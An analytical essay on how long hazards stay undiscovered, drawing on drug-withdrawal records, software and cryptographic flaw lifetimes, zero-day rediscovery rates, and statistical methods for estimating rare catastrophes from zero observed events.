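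The United States largely escaped the harm thalidomide caused elsewhere because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, would not approve it without better evidence of safety. One of her concerns was a report of nerve damage in adults, and investigating it helped keep the drug off the market until researchers established that it caused birth defects. In 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked and to report side effects to the FDA, which is partly why later American records are so good.

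Lester, Neyarapally and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of FDA safety‐related drug label changes in 2010*, examined 371 drugs and found that reports from doctors and patients contributed to 52 per cent of the safety issues behind the 2010 label changes. Manufacturers initiated 58 per cent of the changes and the FDA 42 per cent. The FDA seems to play a larger part in the most serious warnings. For new drugs approved in 2008, it initiated nine of the ten changes to boxed warnings over the following decade, while manufacturers initiated most additions to the ordinary lists of side effects. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* reports that pooled results from many trials led to warnings about suicidal behaviour with antidepressants and heart attacks with the diabetes drug rosiglitazone.

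Suspicions can also prove wrong. Between 2008 and 2019 the FDA published 603 potential safety problems from its database of reports. By December 2021 it had resolved 413 of them, of which 91, or 22 per cent, had led to no regulatory action. This record is a fairer test of warnings than the study of 88 alleged false alarms, because the FDA listed each suspicion before anyone knew the outcome. It is still imperfect, since a cautious regulator may change a label without proof that the drug caused the problem.

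### How far the comparison reaches

Few other inventions get as much scrutiny as drugs. Companies test them on people before sale, and doctors see many of the patients afterwards. Even so, Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that under 10 per cent of harmful reactions reach the FDA's voluntary reporting system. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* notes that reporting databases also do not record how many people took each drug, so they cannot give a rate of harm on their own. The approval register shows what share of drugs proved harmful, but not what share of patients a drug harmed. A building material or a solvent might have fewer known harms only because fewer people looked for them.

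Unlike most products, drugs are also designed to act on the body, which makes unwanted effects more likely. But testing before approval removes many of the worst candidates. The drug studies do not show which of these effects is larger, so the rate for drugs cannot be used to estimate the rate for materials in general, even with a wide margin of error.

Most of the recorded events were also far from catastrophes. Nearly 20 million Americans took at least one of five drugs that left the market between September 1997 and September 1998. Lasser and colleagues cite a newspaper investigation that linked seven withdrawn drugs to 1,002 deaths, though the drugs were only possible contributors. These are serious losses, but a regulator can limit them by stopping sales of one identifiable product, which often has substitutes. By contrast, asbestos remained in millions of buildings after countries banned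 it.

The harms were accidental. Abuse and dependence, the closest the withdrawal data come to deliberate misuse, contributed to 52 of the 462 withdrawals and mostly harmed the users themselves. None of these studies counted how often knowledge gained from a medicine helped someone to injure others. The estimate of 20 per cent over 25 years is a base rate for expert testing that misses a serious side effect, so it cannot be used to estimate how often an invention turns out to be useful as a weapon.

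## How long flaws in software and cryptography stay hidden

Software developers keep better records of when a hazard began than drug regulators do. They store most large programs in a version control system, a database that records every change with its date and author. After developers fix a flaw, researchers can look for the change that introduced it and count the days between the two.

Unlike mesothelioma, a software flaw needs no time to develop. It is in the code from the day a developer adds it, and anyone with access to the code, enough skill and enough patience could find it that same day. How long a flaw stays hidden therefore mostly reflects how well people searched, although later changes to a program can make a harmless error dangerous.

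### Dating a flaw from its repair

The usual way to find when a flaw was introduced starts with the lines of code that the repair altered. A standard command finds the earlier change that last touched each of those lines, and one of these changes probably introduced the flaw. The command often finds several candidates, and it can miss the right one. For example, if someone tidied up a faulty line after it was written, the command finds the tidying instead of the original change.

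To estimate a security flaw's age, Frank Li and Vern Paxson (2017) used the date of the most recent code change that might have introduced it, which gives a minimum age. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) instead averaged the dates of the candidate changes, giving more weight to those that accounted for more of the lines examined. The team tested both methods on 1,171 flaws whose origins developers or researchers had already traced. Li and Paxson's method underestimated the flaws' ages by 347 days on average, and the weighted average overestimated them by 117 days.

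The weighted average is unreliable for any single flaw, because its errors have a standard deviation of more than 900 days. The errors largely cancel out in a group of flaws, so Alexopoulos and colleagues report averages only for 20 flaws or more. With 100 flaws, the margin of error is about half a year.

They call the result the flaw's lifetime. It starts when the developer makes the change and ends with the repair, so it is somewhat longer than the discovery lag, which starts when users receive the change and ends when the flaw is discovered.

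### Security flaws and ordinary bugs

Alexopoulos and colleagues linked 5,914 published security flaws in 11 widely used open-source projects to their repairs. The mean lifetime of a flaw was about four years and the median about three. On average, flaws lasted about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, and seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the web. The longest average was nearly nine years, in the network tool tcpdump.

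The lifetimes closely follow an exponential curve, as they would if searchers had the same chance of finding a flaw each year, however old it was. Half of the flaws on this curve last less than 2.9 years, but a few last well over ten. If discovery does work this way, a ten-year-old flaw is as likely to be found next year as a new one, and long survival is no evidence that a flaw is unusually hard to find.

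The flaws that developers repaired were also getting older, by about 43 days a year on average. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that developers keep adding flaws at a similar or higher rate while the code as a whole ages than that they are adding fewer and working through the old ones, which should have changed the shape of the curve but did not. But they also found that flawed code was younger on average than code in general, and that the gap was growing in Chromium, so some of the older code may now be largely free of flaws.

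Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used a simpler method on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and all Android phones. When kernel developers repair a bug, they often tag the repair with the change that caused the bug. Qu gathered 125,183 bugs with such tags, from 2005 to January 2026. The bugs lasted a mean of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7 years. About 4 per cent lasted more than ten years, and the longest-lived lasted 20.7 years.

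Qu's figures cover bugs of every kind, many of them useless to an attacker, so they do not show how long security flaws stay hidden. Only 158 of Qu's records include a number from the public catalogue of security flaws. In Alexopoulos and colleagues' data, the kernel's security flaws lasted 4.7 years on average, more than twice as long as Qu's bugs. Part of the gap comes from selection, because a flaw that developers catch before release rarely gets a catalogue number. But security flaws may also take longer to find, because many ordinary bugs make a program crash or misbehave and users complain, whereas a security flaw may cause no trouble until someone attacks.

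In one of Qu's examples, a developer repairing a fault in the kernel's networking code in August 2006 introduced another, which nobody fixed until August 2025. The bug escaped notice because it caused trouble only under an unusual workload that lasted about 20 minutes. Repairs can also be incomplete. In January 2024 a developer corrected a suspected error from 2020 without being able to make it cause a crash, and a year later a security researcher found a way around the correction.

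According to Qu, developers repaired 69 per cent of the bugs introduced in 2022 within a year, but none of the 1,033 introduced in 2010. Some of that improvement may be real, but the zero for 2010 is hard to believe. Developers probably seldom tagged their repairs at the time, so the quick ones are missing from the data. Over the whole period, only about 28 per cent of the changes that mention a fix carry a tag.

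### Whether automated testing has helped

Since about 2016, open-source projects have relied heavily on fuzzing, which means automatically feeding a program vast numbers of odd or malformed inputs to find ones that crash it. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzing to raise the average age of repaired flaws at first, as it exposed old ones, and then to lower it. They compared memory errors in the Linux kernel, which fuzzing is well suited to find, with the kernel's other security flaws from 2011 to 2020, and found no significant difference between the trends in average age.

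This is weak evidence against fuzzing. One tool, syzkaller, had already led to more than 3,000 kernel fixes, but most of those bugs never got a catalogue number, so they are missing from the comparison. Fuzzing also kept finding very old flaws as people applied it in new ways. A researcher testing the kernel's USB code reported one batch of flaws in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different team later found more. Two of the five oldest flaws in the hand-traced data were USB flaws that had been in the code for more than 13 years when syzkaller found them.

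Bugs in the kernel's graphics code last 1.4 years on average, while bugs in its code for a vehicle data network, which gets less testing, last 4.2 years. Qu thinks dedicated fuzzing of the graphics code probably explains the difference. That is a reasonable guess, but Qu did not check whether other differences between the two kinds of code could explain it.

A better search method can raise the average age of newly discovered flaws for a while, because it finds old ones that earlier methods missed. AI systems are likely to have the same effect, and they have already found some old flaws.

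### Flaws that someone already knew about

By the time developers repair a flaw, somebody else may have known about it for years. Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied such secret knowledge in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the RAND Corporation. They had rare access to the records of a private group that looks for zero-day vulnerabilities and writes exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, a collection that Ablon and Bogart treated as similar to what a government might hold.

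For 127 of these, Ablon and Bogart estimated how long the flaw stayed secret after the group found it. Many were still secret when the study ended, so averaging only the completed cases would have given too low a figure. They instead used survival analysis, a method from medical research that also accounts for patients still alive when a study ends. The estimated mean was 6.9 years, with a likely range of 5.4 to 8.8, and the median was 5.1 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 1.5 years, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5. The mean is less certain than the median because it depends on extending the survival curve beyond the period the records cover.

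The 6.9 years run from when the group found the flaw, which may have been in the code for years by then, to when the public learned of it. The figure excludes the discovery lag, so it cannot be compared directly with the lifetimes in the code, as the table shows.

| Study | Flaws measured | Start | End | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Published security flaws in 11 projects | Change that introduced the flaw | Repair | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |
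| Qu | Linux kernel bugs of all kinds | Change that introduced the bug | Repair | 2.1 years | 0.7 years |
| Ablon and Bogart | Secretly held security flaws | Private discovery | Public knowledge | 6.9 years | 5.1 years |

Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 0.9 per cent of the flaws in the group's stockpile in 90 days, 5.7 per cent in a year and 40 per cent over the full 14 years. According to Ablon's slides for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the researchers counted the flaws that had become public by the end of each interval, removed them and carried the rest forward with any new finds. The published rate is the median over all the intervals.

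The annual rate and the mean life do not match. If outsiders found a steady 5.7 per cent of the flaws each year, the mean life would be about 17 years. A mean of 6.9 years implies an annual rate of about 13 per cent. Much of the difference probably comes from what each figure includes. The annual rate counts flaws that the group had found only weeks earlier, and apparently also flaws in abandoned products, which nobody is likely to repair. The survival analysis leaves out abandoned products and measures each flaw's life from the day the group found it, so it better indicates how long a particular flaw will stay secret in maintained software.

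Developers removed about 10 per cent of the flaws when they rewrote the code for other reasons, without anyone outside the group noticing them. Such hazards never appear in public lists. Once it had found a flaw, the group took a median of only 22 days to write a working exploit.

### How often a second person finds the same flaw

Rediscovery rates indicate how long a finder can expect to be the only one who knows about a flaw. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public records and reached a higher estimate than RAND's. Of 2,679 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, nearly all of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7 per cent) had been reported independently by at least two parties. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14.0 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. These figures, from October 2017, replaced slightly higher ones from July, which had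 wrongly included repeat reports from the same person and duplicates generated by Google's testing software.

The gap between the studies is widest over short periods. Within three months, a second party had reported 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android flaws, while RAND's 90-day figure was under 1 per cent. Herr and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the studies' different data and questions. They counted any two finders, including a Google employee and an outsider. Many people also hunt for flaws in browsers and phones because the makers pay rewards. RAND compared one highly skilled group with the public, and such a group may look for different flaws and use different methods.

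Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, also suggest that how often people find the same flaw depends on the kind of flaw. Its finders reported the same flaw more than once in 16.9 per cent of the most severe cases, but in over 25 per cent of cases in the next two grades. RAND's estimate is probably closer for flaws that take great skill to find, and Herr and colleagues' for those that many people are looking for, but neither should be used as a rate for all software.

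Herr and colleagues' estimate is probably too low even for the products they studied. They could count a second finder only until the repair became public, because hardly anyone reports a flaw that developers have already fixed. Some projects also keep poor records. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, had been in the code for more than two years when Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's list credits only Mehta, so this well-known rediscovery is not among the 340. Some error goes in the other direction, because when a respected researcher finds a flaw in one component, others start looking there too, so not every pair of discoveries is independent.

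A government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret also needs to know how likely it is that a rival has secretly found the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (the VEP is the US procedure for such decisions) points out that critics of secrecy worry mainly about these rivals. RAND measured how often flaws became public. Neither study covers flaws that a rival intelligence service finds and keeps secret.

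Leaks reveal some of the software flaws that governments hold. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to Herr and colleagues, other attackers had already used one of the five serious flaws in the leak, though five cases are far too few to estimate a rate. Another flaw in the leak enabled the WannaCry worm, which spread around the world in May 2017. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

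All these figures come from before AI systems could search large programs well. The data from RAND and from Herr and colleagues end by 2017, and those from Alexopoulos and colleagues end in 2020. Qu's data run to January 2026, but people and conventional tools found nearly all of those bugs. The rates are a useful baseline, but there is no reason to expect them to hold once many people can run the same capable AI model on the same code, since two of them might well find the same flaws.

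### Flaws in the mathematics

A cryptographic scheme relies on a mathematical problem that people believe is too hard to solve in practice. If someone finds an easier solution, the scheme fails even if the software is correct. No developer's change introduced the flaw, so the discovery lag starts when the scheme is published.

The best count of such failures comes from a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Large quantum computers could break much of today's encryption, so NIST asked cryptographers for replacements and published 69 submissions in December 2017. *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020) reports that researchers had attacked eight of them by the end of that year. The damage ranged from security weaker than the designers claimed to complete failure.

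Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023) returned to the same 69 submissions. By then researchers had broken 48 per cent of them. They had broken 25 per cent of those still unbroken at the end of the competition's first round, and 36 per cent of those that NIST selected for the second round. Selection by experts had therefore not produced a safer group than the unbroken submissions as a whole. One possible reason is that the selected schemes attracted more attackers.

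These rates are much higher than those for medicines, but they describe new designs that NIST had invited everyone to attack before anyone relied on them. They are weak evidence of how often a scheme fails after decades of study and use. Bernstein (2024) notes that systematic research on the risks of different ways of choosing cryptographic algorithms is hard to find, so no good base rate exists for established schemes.

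Some schemes were broken after official approval or long study. A European project recommended the digital signature scheme SFLASH in 2003, and four researchers published a practical break in 2007. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, reached the last stage of NIST's competition before Ward Beullens broke it in 2022.

### SIKE and a theorem from 1997

SIKE, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, was based on an idea that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. In early July 2022, NIST kept it as a candidate for a future standard. Before the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had broken it. Their program broke the smallest version in about an hour on an ordinary processor.

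The break drew on a theorem that the number theorist Ernst Kani published in 1997 for reasons unrelated to cryptography. The theorem was 14 years old when Jao and De Feo proposed their scheme, so a reader who knew both subjects could in principle have seen the problem immediately. Jao said afterwards that the break needed no new mathematics and that someone could have noticed it at any time. The discovery lag was 11 years, counted from the scheme rather than the theorem, because there was no flaw to find until the scheme existed.

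A partial warning came in 2017, when Christophe Petit broke some unusual variants of the scheme, but his method did not work on the version proposed for use. Castryck and Decru's later attack did, and within weeks of it Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale posted their own, using a similar approach they had been working on independently.

SIKE is one of the clearest cases in which faster reading across fields might have shortened the lag, although nothing marked the theorem as relevant among a great many other published results. The break did little harm because hardly anyone depended on SIKE. Google and Cloudflare had tried it on real web traffic in 2019, but only combined with an established method, so an eavesdropper would have had to defeat both. SIKE's designers could not repair it and accepted that nobody should use it.

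### Discoveries kept secret

In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a general technique for finding weaknesses in ciphers. They found that the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had designed for the US government in the 1970s, resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained that the IBM team had known about the technique by 1974 and had designed the cipher to withstand it. The NSA knew about it too, and after discussions with the agency IBM kept it secret, partly to preserve the American lead in cryptography.

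The designers of DES knew about differential cryptanalysis before they released the cipher, so the discovery lag for DES was zero. Judging by the published literature alone, the lag would appear to be 13 years, counted from when DES became a standard in 1977. Keeping the technique secret protected DES users but left other designers unaware of what to guard against. The Japanese cipher FEAL, published in 1987, turned out to be badly vulnerable to it.

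The NSA designed SHA, an algorithm that produces a short fingerprint of a file, and NIST published it in 1993. Two years later NIST replaced it with a version that corrected a flaw the NSA had found but did not explain. Outside researchers published a weakness in the original in 1998.

A flaw's publication date is only the latest date at which someone could have discovered it. Suppose a program carries a flaw for ten years before a researcher reports it, and the repair takes another two years to reach everyone. The recorded discovery lag is ten years and the protection lag is two. If an intelligence agency had secretly found the flaw in the fourth year, the true discovery lag would be four years and the protection lag eight. The danger would still last twelve years, but for six of them the cause would be secrecy rather than ignorance. During those six years, a better search would have helped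 mainly by alerting defenders to a flaw the agency already knew about.

Nobody knows how large this error is on average, but a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş provides some direct evidence. They searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that had used a flaw before it became public. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Nobody had previously known that 11 of these flaws were used before disclosure. The method could find only flaws that eventually became public, so it missed those that were still secret. People who find flaws and keep them secret also look for the most useful ones, so published dates are probably least reliable for the flaws that could do the most harm.

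## What can be inferred from a list of known cases

Lists of published software flaws leave out those that finders have kept secret, and other lists of late-discovered hazards have gaps too. Most lists omit the items that proved harmless, so they cannot be used to calculate the proportion that proved harmful. Editors prefer striking cases. No list can include hazards that are still undiscovered, or a catastrophe that would have left no survivors to record it. Some of these gaps make the past look more dangerous than it was and others make it look safer, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

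### Missing denominators and striking cases

Asbestos, leaded petrol, CFCs and ammonium nitrate make up 4 per cent of widely used materials if there have been 100 comparable ones, and 0.04 per cent if there have been 10,000. There is no agreed count, so either rate depends on a guess at the total. Even without a total, the list can still prove that the hazards of a widely used material are sometimes discovered late.

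A preference for striking cases also inflates the average discovery lag, because hazards caught early are less likely to be written about. Suppose there are 100 hazards, 80 recognised after two years and 20 after forty. The average lag is 9.6 years. A collection that includes a tenth of the quick cases and nine-tenths of the slow ones will contain 8 quick and 18 slow, with an average lag of about 28 years. This bias arises even if every date is correct, and adding more cases chosen the same way would not remove it. The remedy is to choose the cases before anyone knows how they turned out, as drug regulators in effect do when they register every approval.

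### Hazards that nobody has found yet

Right truncation has the opposite effect and makes lags look too short. Suppose developers add flaws to a program at a steady rate for 20 years, and each undiscovered flaw has a 10 per cent chance of being found each year, however old it is. The true average lag is 10 years. But after 20 years people have found only about 57 per cent of the flaws, with an average lag of about 4.8 years. A flaw added in year 12 can be on the list only if someone found it within eight years, so the list leaves out many slow discoveries.

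If r is the yearly rate of discovery and T is the length of the record in years, the share of flaws found is 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT). When r is 0.1 and T is 20, the share is 0.568. The table breaks this share down by the age of the flaw.

| When developers added the flaw | Share found by the end | Average lag of those found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years before the end | 86% | 6.9 years |
| 10 years before the end | 63% | 4.2 years |
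| 5 years before the end | 39% | 2.3 years |
| 2 years before the end | 18% | 1.0 year |
| All flaws | 57% | 4.8 years |

Someone who compared old flaws with new ones would conclude that discovery had become seven times faster, although the search never changed.

The Linux kernel data show the same pattern. In Qu's records, bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average, compared with 3.9 years for 2014, 1.7 for 2018 and 0.8 for 2022. Qu points out that a bug from 2022 cannot yet have lasted ten years, and suggests that the share found within one year is a fairer measure. That share rose from 31 per cent for 2014 to 69 per cent for 2022. But it is a share of the bugs found so far, so truncation affects it too. In the invented example, the same share would be 11 per cent for flaws added 20 years before the end and 52 per cent for those added two years before. Kernel developers may well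 have become faster at finding bugs, but these figures cannot show by how much.

Qu first averaged the lifetimes of bugs repaired in 2025 and got 2.8 years, then averaged the full history since 2005 and got 2.1. Qu attributes the higher figure to a backlog of very old bugs and treats it as the biased one, but the invented example suggests that the lower figure may be further from the truth. In that example, flaws found in the twentieth year have an average lag of about 6.8 years, which is closer to the true 10 than the whole record's 4.8, because nobody could have found an old flaw in the early years. Qu's data have a similar limit, since the records begin in 2005 and a bug repaired in 2008 could not have a recorded lifetime of much more than three years. For networking code, the two averages are 5.2 and 2.9 years. For graphics code, where people find bugs quickly, both are 1.4, as one would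 expect if truncation mainly removes slow discoveries.

The bias is easy to correct if the analyst also knows about the undiscovered items. In the example, people found 57 of every 100 flaws, and the 100 flaws spent a total of 568 years undiscovered. Dividing 57 by 568 gives the correct rate of 10 per cent a year. Drug researchers can make this kind of correction because the approval register includes drugs that have not yet had a warning. Statisticians call such data censored. In truncated data the undiscovered items are missing altogether, so any correction has to assume how discovery would continue after the record ends. The data would contain no evidence of any hazards that existing methods could not detect.

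### When nothing has happened

No invention has ended civilisation, so the observed rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has not yet killed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a simple rule for such cases, often called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n patients, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. This limit is the probability p at which there would be only a 5 per cent chance that all n patients avoid the event, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

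If people have made 1,000 comparable inventions and none has ended civilisation, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the risk is about 0.3 per cent per invention. This is the rate at which 1,000 inventions would have a 5 per cent chance of all being safe. At that rate, the next 1,000 would have the same 5 per cent chance, so the chance that at least one ends civilisation would be 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95 per cent.

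The 95 per cent is calculated from the highest rate that the rule still allows, so it is not a forecast. A rate of zero fits the record better and would make the chance zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5 per cent implies. For example, dividing the 1,000 inventions into ten fields of 100 raises the limit in each field to about 3 per cent per invention, although the inventions are the same.

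Using a worst-case figure can even lead to an underestimate of the danger. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of Smith's newborn daughter, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate exaggerated the chance of a false alarm, and so gave her only a 1.8 per cent chance of having the disorder. A best estimate of that rate, based on what experts knew about the test, gave her a 5.3 per cent chance.

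Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, gives an average instead of a limit. It starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then updates on the evidence. After n trials without the event, the chance of it happening on the next trial is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of it happening at least once in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1). For 1,000 past inventions and 1,000 future ones, the second formula gives 1,000/2,001, or about 50 per cent. The result is close to a half for any two long runs of equal length.

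This is not a forecast either, because its starting assumption, or prior, is absurd for inventions. It implies that, before seeing any evidence, people should have expected half of them to end civilisation. Laplace applied the rule to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, but added that anyone who understood why it rises should be far more confident than the rule suggests.

Statisticians have proposed other priors to express ignorance. Winkler and colleagues show that these usually give similar answers, but not when the event has never happened. The table applies three priors to the same 1,000 safe inventions. Each is a beta distribution, and its two numbers act roughly like counts of imaginary harmful and harmless cases seen before the real ones.

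| Prior | Chance for the next invention | Chance of at least one in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), Laplace's | 0.10% | 50% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior | 0.05% | 29% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.01% | 7% |

Winkler and colleagues recommend using a prior that reflects what people already know. Their example is a new dye for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old dye caused one in about 0.15 per cent of patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent for the new dye, twelve times the old dye's risk, while a prior based on the old dye gives a 95 per cent limit of 0.11 per cent. The old dye is a sensible guide to the new one, but nobody has an equally good guide to an invention that could end civilisation. People with different views about physics or human nature can therefore reasonably start from different priors, and they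 will still disagree after seeing 1,000 safe inventions.

The answer also depends on which cases count as comparable. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of human extinction within 50 years of an invention that people might reasonably have feared would cause it. With the Jeffreys prior and no extinctions, the estimate is 1/(2 + 2n), where n is the number of such inventions. Counting individual inventions gave about 0.6 per cent, which implies that n was about 80. Counting broad categories gave 5 per cent. Using different criteria for which past inventions would have seemed threatening gave 6.3 per cent, which implies that n was seven. Freitas-Groff suggests treating these figures as something like upper bounds, because they ignore everything else people know, including how long humanity has survived.

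Critics call this problem "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps citing the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that listing them at least shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. This is a fair reason to list the comparisons, but it doesn't justify averaging their results.

A count of zero is also only as reliable as the search that produced it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that reports no harms to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Many of the 1,000 inventions would be recent and would have had less time to do harm than the older ones. Inventions also interact, and treating each as a separate trial misses dangers that arise only when two are combined.

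### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Survivorship bias arises when a sample includes only survivors. It hardly affects the record of harm from asbestos or medicines, because many people survived to document it. But anyone who studies the risk of human extinction will find that it has never happened, however high the true risk was.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) raised this worry in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which discusses disasters that could destroy the whole planet, including those people had feared from the Long Island collider. They addressed it by using the Earth's age. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. According to a later account of their calculation, this rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, an average interval of less than 2.5 billion years between such disasters.

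Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that past frequencies systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that destroy observers. In their example, a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of happening in each period, and people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. In 50 per cent of cases no catastrophe happens, and in 5 per cent one happens and people survive. Survivors therefore find a catastrophe in only 5 of every 55 periods, or one in 11, although the true rate is one in two.

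Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. If such catastrophes were frequent, people would probably not have lasted this long, so their survival is evidence that the rate is low. This lowers the estimate by as much as the selection effect raises it, so the observed frequency is a good guide. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history from safety. The Martian would estimate the rate from the observed frequency, and someone on Earth with the same facts should get the same answer.

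Thomas's argument seems better than the opposing intuition, which comes from cases like a fishing net with six-inch holes. Catching only large fish in such a net is no evidence of how many small ones are in the pond. But the size of the holes usually has nothing to do with the fish, whereas how long people survive depends on how often catastrophes happen. Thomas acknowledges that the argument relies on a disputed view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances.

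For natural hazards, the dispute may make little practical difference. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. From this, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) concluded in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. They then tested four models of how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. In the simplest, where this depends on a single chance event, the bias changed the limits by less than a factor of two. If extinction were frequent, the few species that reached this stage would have done so quickly and would see a short history behind them. The bias became severe only when a species needed an almost fixed time of nearly 200,000 years to reach this stage, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible.

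Humanity's long survival offers no reassurance about nuclear or biological warfare, which early humans never faced. For new inventions, the short record is a bigger problem than survivorship bias. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of people, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, would still leave billions of witnesses, so survivorship bias cannot explain why history contains no technological disaster of that size.

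### Hazards of a new kind

A list of known cases can also be used to estimate the chance that the next hazard found will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the share of known cases that are the only one of their kind. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

A hypothetical list of 40 late-discovered hazards contains 15 slow poisons, nine explosions, six hazards that damage the atmosphere, four that build up in food, and six that are each the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next hazard will be of a new kind is 6/40, or 15 per cent. This estimate comes from treating a randomly chosen hazard on the list as if it were the next find. In 6 cases out of 40, no other hazard on the list is of the same kind.

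Unlike a simple count, the estimate allows for kinds of hazard that nobody has seen. But it assumes that people will keep searching in the same way, and a new method might find hazards that the old ones always missed. It also depends on how finely people divide the kinds. If every hazard counts as unique, the estimated chance that the next one will be new is 100 per cent, and if they all count as "harm from a product", it is zero. The method would fail badly on a collection like *Late lessons from early warnings*, because its editors would have had little reason to include two cases that taught the same lesson. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so a 15 per cent chance of a new kind of hazard could be a chance of something as minor as a rash.

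### Steinhardt's count of catastrophes

*Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, instead counts disasters directly, whatever their cause. Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world's population at the time. He found 85 events that had killed at least 0.1 per cent of humanity, including 33 wars, 28 famines and 15 epidemics.

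Seventeen events killed at least 1 per cent of humanity in less than a decade. Eleven of them have occurred since 1500, a rate of about 2 per cent a year. Among events of this size, those that kill ten times as many people are roughly a tenth as frequent, so a catastrophe that kills 10 per cent would have a yearly rate of about 0.2 per cent, or a 5 per cent chance in 25 years. The 2 per cent figure is based on only 11 events, and the 0.2 per cent figure depends mostly on the assumption that the pattern holds. Steinhardt warns that many historical death tolls involve guesswork. The number of recorded catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, probably in part because people kept better records.

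Steinhardt uses this history to argue that technology in general cannot have raised the rate of catastrophes far above the base rate, because people have developed a great many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe as Steinhardt defines it. Steinhardt is concerned about engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and AI because they resemble the historical causes, such as organisms that copy themselves and organised groups that seek power. Steinhardt expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5 per cent chance over 25 years.

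The count may understate technology's role because it classifies events by their immediate cause. Most deaths in the European colonisation of the Americas were from disease, so they are listed under epidemics, even though ocean-going ships carried the diseases there. Steinhardt stresses that many catastrophes had several causes, which makes it harder to say that technology caused none of them.

A more serious objection is that harm can come long after people gain the capability to cause it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is about what people could do, and a death toll records only what they did. Nuclear arsenals greatly increased how many people a war could kill, but the count omits them because no government has used them on that scale. If the chance of a large nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year for 80 years, there would still have been a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one. With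 no such war in that time, the rule of three gives an upper limit of nearly 4 per cent on the annual chance. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* argues more generally that the probability of the most severe catastrophes cannot be measured from past events, because none has ever happened.

This objection can be taken too far. Eighty years without a nuclear war is some evidence that deterrence or restraint works, and it makes a yearly risk of 10 per cent or more very hard to believe. The lag also matters less for a capability that many people have long had, because each has had a chance to use it. Steinhardt's count is most useful for old dangers that are still present, such as pandemics and famine, and least useful for newly acquired capabilities.

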